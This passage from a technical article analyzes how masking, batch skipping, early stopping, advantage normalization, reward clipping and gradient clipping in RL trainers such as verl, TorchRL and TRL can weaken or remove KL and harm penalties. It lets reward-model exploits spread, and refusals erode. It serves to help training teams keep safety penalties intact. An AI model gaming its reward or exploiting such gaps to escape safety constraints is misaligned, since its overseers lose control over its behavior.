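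A setting that teams would normally choose for speed determines whether a KL loss still acts on rejected tokens. In the default "decoupled" mode, the trainer recomputes each batch's log-probabilities with the training software before the first update. The code in verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* compares them with the generating software's values and then overwrites the batch's `response_mask`. The KL loss is an average over that same mask, according to the copy of verl's loss function in a Chinese blog post, qlhh (2025), *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*. A rejected token therefore loses both its policy gradient and its KL gradient.

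In verl's "bypass" mode, the trainer saves time by using the generating software's log-probabilities directly. It computes the rejection mask inside the policy loss and leaves the batch's own mask unchanged, so the KL loss still acts on rejected tokens. This is based on the October 2025 copy of the loss function. verl has since moved that file, so a team should check its own version.

A third option, IcePop, gives tokens outside the limits an importance weight of zero. Li notes that IcePop doesn't change `response_mask`, so it also keeps the KL loss on those tokens.

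| Setting | When the code compares the policies | Reward gradient on a dropped token | KL loss on a dropped token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchRL, `kl_mask_threshold` | Every update | Removed | Removed |
| verl rejection, decoupled mode | Once per batch | Removed | Removed |
| verl rejection, bypass mode | Every update | Removed | Kept |
| verl IcePop, decoupled mode | Once per batch | Removed | Kept |

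verl's decoupled mode is less risky than the table suggests. It compares the policies before the first update, so it rejects tokens because of software mismatch or old samples, and drift within the batch can't trigger it. TorchRL repeats the comparison at every update, so an exploit that is spreading quickly can escape the KL loss.

Other libraries store rejections as weights. Swift's documentation page *training inference mismatch* describes masking as setting the importance weight of a token or an answer to zero. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.workers.utils.losses*, written for diffusion models, stores its rejection mask as weights and adds the KL loss separately. In both designs, the KL term still applies unless the code also multiplies it by those weights.

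Using one mask to remove both the KL loss and the reward gradient can be useful. Suppose the reference model and the generating software both give a token a probability of 0.9, but a routing error in the training software gives it 0.001. The k3 derivative is then −899, and TorchRL doesn't clamp k3, so the shared mask prevents a huge update based on an incorrect probability. A k2 penalty would give a derivative of −6.8, which is small enough to leave unmasked. Teams that want to keep the KL correction on every token could switch to k2 and give the KL term its own mask.

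When a penalty is part of the reward, its size depends on whether the trainer rejects tokens before or after subtracting it. verl's penalty code multiplies the KL estimate by the response mask, and its GRPO code adds up the rewards over a whole answer. Rejecting tokens first therefore removes their share of the penalty from the total, while rejecting them afterwards leaves that share to be carried by the rest of the answer.

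### Filters on equal rewards and overlong answers

When every answer in a GRPO group contains the same exploit and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so only the KL loss can pull the policy back. In that case, verl's advantage code doesn't change the mask, so the KL loss still applies to the group.

Some recipes discard these groups because the policy learns nothing about the task from them. DAPO loses no safety penalty this way, since it has no KL term. But NeMo RL offers the same filter in a trainer that can also use a KL penalty. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes its `dynamic_sampling` function as selecting prompts whose standard deviation is not zero. A prompt that the function doesn't select contributes no gradient, not even from the KL penalty.

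The filter removes more of the KL penalty as an exploit takes over. Suppose each group has 16 answers, the exploit always earns full reward, and all other answers earn nothing. When the policy uses the exploit in 90 percent of its answers, about 19 percent of groups contain only exploits and are dropped. At 99 percent, 85 percent of groups are dropped. The filter doesn't change the reward gradient, which was already zero in those groups, but only the remaining 15 percent of groups contribute to the KL loss. This makes the penalty on these prompts almost seven times weaker relative to the reward. A trainer could avoid this by keeping the discarded groups for the KL loss alone, but that would use the computing time the filter was meant to save.

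Trainers may also exclude answers that reach the length limit, because a cut-off answer can earn a misleading score. With the loss function that qlhh reproduces, zeroing such an answer's response mask would remove its KL loss, but zeroing only its advantage would not. Repeated text is a known symptom of over-optimization and can easily reach the length limit, so a filter that zeroes the mask may exempt some of the worst answers from the KL penalty.

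### Skipped batches

TRL's former PPO trainer skipped a batch if its average importance ratio exceeded 10. This discarded the whole update, including the effect of any KL penalty in the reward.

Ordinary drift should rarely trigger this rule. The importance ratio has an expected value of 1 over the sampling policy's own samples, however far the current policy has moved, as long as the sampling policy gives some probability to everything the current policy might write. An average above 10 therefore usually comes from a few extreme tokens or from faulty log-probabilities. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, one token with a ratio of 10,000 is enough to trigger the rule and cancel the penalty on the other 999.

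A user posted the log of an extreme case in *Unstable PPO training*, an undated post on Hugging Face's forum. The user was training a model with a reward model built to judge whether a paragraph answers a question. TRL reported an average ratio of 2,373,949,488,889,856 and skipped the batch. It then warned of a KL of −5529.82, and the run failed with invalid numbers. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure.

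At least one token in that batch must have had a ratio at least as high as the average. Since no probability exceeds 1, that token's recorded sampling probability was at most 1 in 2.4 quadrillion. A model would practically never sample such a token, so the log-probabilities were probably wrong. TRL's warning included a suggestion to check the text-generation settings.

The negative KL, impossible for a true KL, points the same way. It also reverses the penalty. With $\beta=0.04$, subtracting $\beta$ times −5,530 from the reward adds a bonus of about 221 points. Skipping one batch did nothing about the source of these numbers. The log is a good example of a skip that failed to rescue a broken run, but it says little about whether the rule would weaken a penalty in a healthy one. (Mixed-precision training can also skip steps, after a numerical overflow.)

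### Early stopping within a batch

FSRL's early stop has a default KL target of 0.02. After each full pass over the batch, FSRL averages the difference between the old and new log-probabilities. It stops updating on that batch if the average exceeds 1.5 times the target (0.03 by default).

Early stopping ends reward and safety updates together. It never removes the safety gradient completely, because the first pass always finishes, and it does not change the balance between reward and safety in the updates that take place. But a strong correction toward safe behavior can also trigger the stop, because it moves the policy away from the sampling policy. The rule therefore slows a return to safe behavior as much as a departure from it.

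The limit applies to each batch separately. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 90 percent of the time and the refusal is a single token. Training on each batch lowers the refusal rate until the KL from the sampling policy reaches 0.03. The trainer then collects a new batch.

| Batches completed | Refusal rate | KL from that batch's sampling policy | KL from the reference model |
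|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.03 | 2.27 |

After ten batches the policy almost never refuses, although no batch exceeded the limit. The KLs of the ten steps add up to 0.3 nats, but the KL from the reference model is 2.27 nats, because KL grows faster than the number of steps when the steps all go in the same direction. If they went in random directions, much of the movement would cancel.

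Averaging over tokens loosens the limit further for language models. In a 500-token answer, an average of 0.03 nats per token allows a total of 15 nats, all of which could come from one token. FSRL's estimate also keeps the sign of each difference, so tokens that have become more likely can offset tokens that have become less likely. A low average therefore doesn't show that every token stayed close to the sampling policy.

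### Stopping the whole run

A team can also limit drift by ending training before the policy has moved too far from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against small reward models and graded the results with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the larger model's score at a given distance from the reference model.

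Later work found cases where the KL penalty does more than early stopping, so a team that loses the penalty can't always get the same result by stopping sooner. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used a similar artificial judge, reported that a small KL penalty combined with several reward models prevented over-optimization without lowering performance. In the *ReToolSQL* experiments described in the first section, a temporary penalty prevented an early collapse in entropy. Stopping the unpenalized run when its entropy collapsed would have avoided the later stall in accuracy, but it would also have given up the rest of the training.

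Neither result directly contradicts Gao and colleagues, because the ensemble experiments changed the reward signal as well as the penalty, and ReToolSQL used a different kind of task. Together, the two results suggest that the penalty can change the path training takes as well as how far it goes.

Stopping also works only if the team measures drift from the fixed reference model. FSRL's measure would be 0.03 after each of the ten batches in the table, so it would give the team no more reason to stop after the tenth than after the first. Stopping doesn't undo the drift, so to recover the earlier behavior, the team has to return to a saved checkpoint or train further with a working penalty.

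## Reward and advantage normalization

Unlike masks and early stopping, which discard updates, normalization keeps updates but changes their size. It can rescale the reward without rescaling the penalty. Normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, and the division interferes with the penalty more than the subtraction does.

### Subtracting a mean

Subtracting the same number $b$ from the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the expected gradient when the answers are the policy's own samples. The subtraction adds $-b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ to the gradient, and that expectation is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof, which requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled answer.

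GRPO breaks that condition slightly, because the group mean includes each answer's own reward. In a group of $G$ answers, this multiplies the expected reward gradient by $(G-1)/G$, a reduction of about 6 percent for 16 answers and 25 percent for four. A KL loss doesn't shrink, so the penalty becomes slightly stronger relative to the reward. verl also offers a leave-one-out version that rescales to undo the shrinkage.

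The subtraction also cancels any penalty that all the answers share, so if 16 answers to a prompt are equally harmful, the harm penalty has no effect on the update. This doesn't bias training, since the group contains no safer answer for the policy to learn from.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each centered reward by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group but leaves the KL loss alone. For one prompt and a large group, the average update is therefore

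$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

The factor outside the brackets changes the size of the update. The balance between reward and penalty depends on the coefficient inside, which is $\beta\sigma$ instead of $\beta$.

With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate $p$, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since $\sigma$ is 0.5 at 50 percent success and about 0.1 at 99 percent, the penalty is five times weaker on prompts where the model almost always earns the reward, whether legitimately or through an exploit. It is just as weak at 1 percent, where a model that usually fails has just found an exploit.

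*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the same factor in a different way. It shows that normalization changes the reward gradient from the gradient of $p$ to the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The slope of that function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, multiplies the reward's gradient but not the penalty's.

Real groups are small enough to soften the effect. If one answer in a group of $G$ differs from the rest, $\sigma$ is already about $1/\sqrt G$, and if none differs, the group has no reward gradient at all. Averaging over all possible groups gives these effective coefficients for a nominal $\beta$ of 0.04:

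| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 64 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 90% | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 0.0040 | 0.0059 | 0.011 |
| 99.9% | 0.0013 | 0.0051 | 0.010 |

With DeepSeekMath's groups of 64, the penalty is 3.4 times weaker on a prompt with 99 percent success than on one with 50 percent. With groups of 16, it is about 2 times weaker, or about 13 times weaker if the trainer also drops equal-reward groups, as in the previous section.

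Even a factor of two to four can determine whether an exploit takes over. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, the reference model writes the exploit once in 1,000 answers, and $\beta=0.2$. Without the division, the best policy uses the exploit 13 percent of the time. With the division and groups of 16, the reward outweighs even a correctly computed KL gradient until the exploit rate passes 99.999 percent. At $\beta=0.04$, nearly every answer uses the exploit by the end of training, with or without the division.

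Learned reward models can produce much smaller spreads. If the scores in a group differ by only about 0.001, GRPO still scales them up to a standard deviation of 1, and the effective coefficient falls from 0.04 to 0.00004. Differences that small may be just noise in the reward model. verl adds a constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but at 0.000001 it is too small to prevent this.

### Reasons to keep the division, and Dr. GRPO

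The division makes training insensitive to the scale of the reward. A team can swap in a reward model whose scores are ten times as large without changing the balance between the reward and the KL loss. Without the division, the swap would make the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation also seems to help learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyzes this division as a kind of adaptive step size, with larger steps on some prompts than on others. Its experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 500 iterations with three random seeds, dividing either by each prompt's own standard deviation or by a single global one. Dividing per prompt raised final accuracy by 1.1 points on the easier problems (97.2 against 96.1 percent), 1.8 on harder ones, and 2.6 on the hardest set (58.3 against 55.7). A global standard deviation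 would keep the effective $\beta$ the same for every prompt, but a team that used one to get a uniform penalty would give up roughly these gains.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue against dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Their method, Dr. GRPO, keeps the mean subtraction but drops this division. It also drops GRPO's division by answer length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers. Dividing by length reduces a harm cost in the same way, so a harmful answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the downward push per token that an equally harmful answer of 1,000 tokens gets. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including those in TRL and verl.

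They tested the change by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't test a safety penalty in this work, because they set $\beta$ to zero throughout. They reasoned that training with a rule-based verifier doesn't need a KL penalty.

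If a team uses a KL loss, switching to Dr. GRPO restores the nominal KL coefficient. In verl, this only requires turning off `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, which is on by default. With pass-or-fail rewards and an unchanged $\beta$, this change makes the penalty about twice as strong relative to the reward at a 50 percent success rate, and nearly four times as strong at 99 percent in groups of 16. A $\beta$ tuned with normalization on therefore needs retuning when it is off, and vice versa.

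### Penalties inside a normalized reward

If a penalty is already part of the reward, normalization divides it and the task reward by the same number, so their ratio within any one group stays the same. But the division also limits how large the total can be, which has some odd effects in GRPO.

Suppose one of 16 answers is catastrophic and the other 15 are harmless and otherwise equal. The catastrophic answer gets an advantage of −3.75 whether its penalty is 1 or 1,000, because a larger penalty raises $\sigma$ in proportion. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on which answer scores higher, so *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) compares that case to learning from pairwise preferences.

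Normalization can also make a KL penalty in the reward either negligible or the only influence on the update, depending on whether the other rewards in the group happen to be equal. verl's GRPO function adds up the token rewards over the whole answer before normalizing, so every token in the answer shares one KL score. Suppose these totals vary by about 5 nats within a group, and $\beta=0.001$. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the reward's spread is around 0.5 and the penalty's is 0.005, so the penalty contributes about 1 percent of the update. If all the answers are right, only the penalty's differences remain, and dividing by their standard deviation scales them up to the normal size of an advantage. In that group, a $\beta$ of 0.001 and a $\beta$ of 1 give practically the same update.

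*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tried this placement on three Qwen3 base models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, using about 12,000 mathematics problems. All three runs collapsed, which the paper attributes to the KL distorting the group's mean and standard deviation. Runs with k1 in the reward were stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, so the placement doesn't always cause collapse. The two papers' setups differ in more than one way.

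The paper proposes normalizing only the verifier's reward, then subtracting from each token's advantage $\beta$ times the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. Early tokens are therefore also penalized for later drift. On the AIME 2024 problems, the largest model solved 63.9 percent at least once in 16 attempts with this method, compared with 51.3 percent with a KL loss and 53.1 percent with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the ordinary KL loss (46.5 against 41.1 percent). Because the correction is applied after the division by $\sigma$, its effective coefficient is still $\beta\sigma$. The method distributes the penalty better across tokens, but the penalty remains just as weak on prompts with a high success rate.

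### Whitening in PPO

PPO trainers often normalize across the whole batch instead of within a group. In verl 0.5, the PPO advantage function computes advantages from the token rewards, including any KL penalty, and the critic's predictions. It then whitens the advantages, which means subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

After whitening, the advantages always have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the task's part of the advantage has a spread of 1, the penalty's part has a spread of 10 before multiplying by $\beta$, and the two are uncorrelated. The typical pushes are then:

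| $\beta$ | Push from the penalty | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases the penalty's push by only 41 percent but cuts the reward's by 86 percent. The penalty still outweighs the reward, so the balance point moves as intended. But raising $\beta$ in an emergency mainly weakens the task reward. It can't bring the policy back much faster, because the penalty's push is already close to its maximum.

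An extreme advantage on one token weakens the training signal from every other token in the batch, because normalization divides all advantages by their standard deviation. If 10,000 advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and one token then gets a penalty of 200, the standard deviation rises to about 2.2. Every other token's normalized advantage, including any part that comes from a penalty, shrinks by more than half.

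### Clipping the reward before or after the penalty

Many trainers clip rewards to a fixed range so that a few extreme scores can't dominate. If the reward includes a KL penalty, it matters whether the trainer clips before or after subtracting the penalty. LightRFT, a training library from OpenDILab, uses a safe order. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.models.utils*, a function clips the task reward, if the team has set a range, and then subtracts the KL penalty at every token without clipping the result.

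The table compares this with the reverse order, for a range of −5 to 5 and KL costs added up over the answer.

| Task reward | KL cost | Clip, then subtract | Subtract, then clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | −8 | −5 |
| 2 | 30 | −28 | −5 |

In the second row, an exploit has raised the reward model's score to 12. LightRFT's order gives the answer a negative total, while the reverse order gives it the highest total possible. In the last two rows, the reverse order gives the same total to an answer that has drifted three times as far. Once every answer to a prompt is that far from the reference model, all the totals equal −5, and subtracting their mean leaves zero for each answer, with no signal to correct the drift.

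Clipping the task reward before applying the KL penalty also strengthens the penalty, because it limits how much reward an exploit can get. With rewards in a range of width $B$ and a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the best policy can raise one answer's odds relative to another's by at most a factor of $e^{B/\beta}$.

### Clipping harm scores

Harm scores need the opposite treatment, because clipping the cost limits the penalty itself. PKU-Alignment's training script for Safe RLHF sets a score limit of 50, but doesn't show whether the trainer applies it before or after adding the KL penalty. A limit of 50 probably has little effect on scores of a few points, such as those in the earlier example of a cap on $\lambda$.

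Clipping costs too tightly could hide a constraint violation. Suppose nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, above the allowed maximum of zero, so $\lambda$ should rise. If the trainer clips costs at 5 before updating $\lambda$, the average becomes −0.4, the constraint appears satisfied, and $\lambda$ falls.

Even without clipping, a model can meet a limit on average cost while still causing harm, because very safe answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and proposes a constraint that applies to nearly every prompt and answer instead. Clipping only the high costs makes the compensation worse, because harmful answers then count for less against the safe ones.

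### Dividing by 1 + λ

The combined advantage in OmniSafe, described above with ratio clipping, is

$$\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

where $A_R$ is the reward advantage and $A_C$ the cost advantage. The weights on the two always add up to 1.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

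As with whitening, the ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight is still $\lambda$, so a rising multiplier shifts the balance toward cost without limit. But the cost weight itself never exceeds 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 9 increases the push against harmful actions by an eighth and halves the push toward reward. Dividing is reasonable, because an undivided $\lambda$ of 99 would multiply the size of the updates and could wreck the policy. It becomes a problem only if a team expects a high multiplier to speed up the correction.

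FSRL has an option that divides the reward and cost advantages by their own batch standard deviations before combining them. If one action in 100 has a cost of 1 and the rest have none, the costly action's normalized cost advantage is about 10. If half of all actions have that cost, it is 1. The option therefore penalizes each harmful action heavily when harm is rare but less as harm becomes common, and $\lambda$ has to rise to compensate.

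### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of separate normalization to GRPO, because adding up several rewards before normalizing loses information. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first, adds the results, and then normalizes over the batch. With this method, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch normalization.

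GDPO helps a safety reward mainly when violations are rare. Suppose half of 16 answers solve the task, and one answer fails a harm check worth one point. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the failed check contributes about −1.6 to that answer's advantage under ordinary GRPO and −3.75 under GDPO, before batch normalization. The contribution from solving the task hardly changes.

GDPO doesn't help when the two rewards trade off exactly. If two of three answers are helpful but harmful and the third is harmless but unhelpful, each answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues use this pattern as an example where GDPO gives nonzero advantages. Each reward has nonzero advantages on its own, but with equal weights each answer's two advantages cancel when added, so the update is zero under both methods.

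The experiments measured format, length and correctness, not harm. The first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on a public benchmark.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
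| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows a risk of dropping the division to restore the KL penalty. The format reward has a much smaller range than the correctness score, and the division gives it full weight whenever the answers in a group are equally correct. Removing the division means it never gets full weight, which may be why the model failed to learn the format. A model could similarly fail to learn from a small safety reward added to a large task reward.

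In the second experiment, models solved mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 29.8 percent before training to 29.4 percent with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO. The model exceeded the length limit in 6.5 percent of answers with GDPO and 10.8 percent with GRPO.

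Adjusting the reward weights alone did not reliably set the priorities between rewards. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent. The corresponding design for safety would give the task reward only when an answer passes the harm check, so that task reward could not make up for a violation.

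verl's version of GDPO can drop a KL penalty altogether. As of July 2026, its function reads the separate reward scores that the team has listed in the configuration. It uses the token-level rewards, where a reward-side KL penalty would be, only if those separate scores are missing. Unless other code adds the penalty back, a team that combines GDPO with KL in the reward trains with no KL correction, even though $\beta$ is positive. A KL loss avoids this. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to use a search engine, pairs GDPO with a separate KL coefficient in its objective.

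*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids moving statistics by measuring the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, on a fixed set of data, and using those values throughout training. The scale of each reward then stays fixed while the policy changes. If GRPO then divides by each group's standard deviation, the effective $\beta$ still varies from group to group.

### When an intact penalty fails

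A KL penalty can fail even if no part of the code weakens it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

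The proof uses a policy that makes enormous rewards slightly more common. This policy copies the reference model except that it produces rewards above a threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$, which raises the average reward by at least about $c$. The table shows the KL for $c=10$ with two kinds of reward tail.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the reward exceeds it | KL if the tail falls as $t^{-3}$ | KL if the tail falls as $e^{-t}$ |
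|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the same gain in reward requires less and less KL divergence from the reference model as the threshold rises. If the true quality of answers is light-tailed and the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, quality stays at the reference model's level while the measured reward grows without limit.

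The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't establish that training finds them. A policy that earns a million points once in 100,000 answers is hard to discover by sampling. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, then lowering $\beta$ raises quality without limit. They say the independence assumption probably fails in practice, which would explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall under heavy optimization.

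They tested two open reward models and mostly found light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and only one model's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1 percent of its answers would gain 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These results make the extreme case unlikely for those two models, but they provide little evidence about newer reward models or about rewards such as profit, which can have heavy tails.

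Using the chi-squared divergence as the penalty could fix this problem. It averages the squared ratio of the two probabilities over the reference model's samples, so it penalizes making a rare event common much more heavily. In the table's heavy-tailed example, it grows with the threshold instead of shrinking. If the reference model's rewards have finite variance, limiting this divergence also limits the gain in average reward.

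Bounding the reward is simpler, and Kwa and colleagues note that it rules out the catastrophic case. Group normalization has a similar effect, since one answer in a group of 16 can't get an advantage above 3.75, however large its score. This limit is a reason to divide by the group's standard deviation, despite the division's effect on the KL loss.

The damage done by bounding a reward depends on what the extreme scores mean. Clipping score changes to between −1 and 1 has long been routine for Atari games. But a stock-trading agent that learns from clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a ruinous one. Harm is more like trading losses, so a team that bounds the task reward from above should still let the harm penalty grow with the severity of the harm.

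## Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers

The backward pass combines the gradients of the reward and the penalty into one vector. Most trainers then clip this vector, shortening it if it exceeds a set length, and the optimizer rescales each coordinate. Some variants of these operations remove a safety penalty. The standard forms do not, but they limit how fast a large penalty can correct the policy.

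### Clipping by global norm

PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* treats all the gradients as one long vector $g$ and computes its norm (its length). If the norm exceeds a limit $c$, the function shrinks every coordinate by the same factor:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|g\|+10^{-6}}\right)$$

A 2025 version of the policy-update code in ByteDance's verl adds the KL loss to the policy loss and clips their combined gradient once, which shrinks the reward and penalty gradients together.

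Suppose the clipping limit is 1. The reward's gradient has norm 1 and pushes the policy away from the reference model, while the penalty's gradient points the opposite way.

| Norm of penalty gradient | Net pull back before clipping | Reward's part after clipping | Penalty's part after clipping | Net pull back after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
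| 50 | 49 | 0.020 | 1.020 | 1 |
| 500 | 499 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 1 |

In the third row, the penalty's gradient is 50 times as large as the reward's both before and after clipping. The ratio also stays the same if the two gradients are at right angles, where clipping shrinks the reward's part to 0.02 and the penalty's to 0.9998.

The penalty saturates here, since the net pull stops growing at 1, but this is milder than the saturation of k3 because norm clipping shrinks the reward gradient as well. Clipping slows the policy's return to the balance point but does not move that point, because the two gradients cancel there and their sum is too small to clip.

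Clipping preserves the relative weight of reward and penalty only within a single step, though. Suppose training on ordinary tasks slightly erodes the policy's refusals in every batch, but only one batch in ten contains the harmful prompts on which the penalty can measure the erosion. Nine batches each push the policy away from refusing with gradient norm 1, and the tenth pulls it back with norm 49. Plain gradient descent would move the policy back by a net 40 units over the ten steps, but clipping to norm 1 reduces the tenth step to 1 unit, so the policy ends up 8 units further away. Larger batches reduce this problem because more of them contain harmful prompts.

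### Why trainers clip

The best reason to clip is that gradient spikes can destroy a run. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained partly on volunteers' computers, traces many sudden spikes to penalized tokens with huge importance ratios. The team capped those ratios at 4, a method similar to dual-clip. The gradient norm still rose, but more slowly, and this rise was worse in larger models and often came before a collapse.

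Lowering the norm limit to between 0.05 and 0.1 delayed the collapses without slowing learning much. Raising the weight of the KL penalty also delayed collapse but slowed learning, so the team didn't rely on it. The final run used a norm limit of 0.1.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) gives further evidence that shrinking noisy updates can reduce drift. Its variant of GRPO scales down the update when extreme samples from an older policy dominate the batch. On a question-answering task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the KL stayed near zero with this variant but spiked under ordinary GRPO.

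A penalty can also cause a gradient spike, as the unclamped k3 KL estimator does on a heavily suppressed token. Norm clipping keeps that token from causing a destructively large weight update, but it also shrinks the reward gradient and the penalty gradients from all other tokens to almost nothing in that step.

How often a given limit clips the gradient depends on the run. *ZClip* (2025), a paper on pretraining, points out that gradient norms change greatly during training while the usual limit stays fixed. If the norm is normally 0.1, a limit of 1.0 lets it grow tenfold before clipping starts.

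### Clipping by element, by module and by loss term

PyTorch also has a function that clamps each coordinate of the gradient separately. This can change the gradient's direction, and it weakens a penalty that acts strongly on a few weights. Suppose the reward's gradient is 0.01 on each of 10,000 weights, which gives it a norm of 1, and the penalty's gradient is 50 on a single weight. Clamping every coordinate at 1 leaves the reward's gradient almost unchanged and cuts the penalty's from 50 to about 1. If the penalty's gradient has the same norm but is spread evenly over the 10,000 weights, it is 0.5 on each, and the clamp does nothing.

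*AGGC* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) takes a position between the two extremes. It keeps a running average of the gradient norm for each group of modules, such as all the query projections, and limits the group's norm to a range around that average. Li, Wu and Chang argue that a global limit lets a few volatile modules shrink the updates of stable ones. In supervised fine-tuning with small adapter modules, their method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on grade-school mathematics from 69.5 to 72.9 percent. They also applied it to GRPO. Within a group, the reward and the penalty keep their relative weight. But if the penalty acts mainly through one group and the reward through another, a sudden rise in the penalty's gradient triggers clipping only in the penalty's group.

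Clipping each loss term's gradient before adding them is worse than clipping the sum. With a limit of 1, a penalty gradient of 5 or 500 shrinks to 1, and an opposing reward gradient of 1 cancels it, so the policy stays wherever it has drifted. verl avoids this by clipping the sum. A team could introduce the problem by accident if it ran separate backward passes for the reward and a harm cost and clipped after each one.

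### Adam's response to a sudden penalty

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$, the average gradient, and $v$, the average squared gradient. With the usual settings, each step updates them as

$$m\leftarrow0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2$$

and moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. (A correction for the first steps of training is left out here.)

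In a hypothetical example, the reward has long had a steady gradient of 1 on one weight, so each step moves the weight away from the reference by the learning rate. A penalty then appears in a single batch.

| Penalty gradient | Adam's next step, no clipping | Adam's next step, gradient clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 away | 0.80 away |
| 50 | 2.2 back | 0.80 away |
| 500 | 3.1 back | 0.80 away |
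| 5,000 | 3.2 back | 0.80 away |

Even without clipping, Adam limits each step to about 3.2 times the learning rate, because a larger gradient also raises $v$. Clipping shrinks the penalty's gradient to the size of an ordinary one, which is too small to overcome the momentum in $m$, so the weight keeps moving the wrong way. If the penalty lasts, $m$ changes sign within several steps, and the weight eventually moves back by about one learning rate per step, whether the penalty's gradient is 50 or 500.

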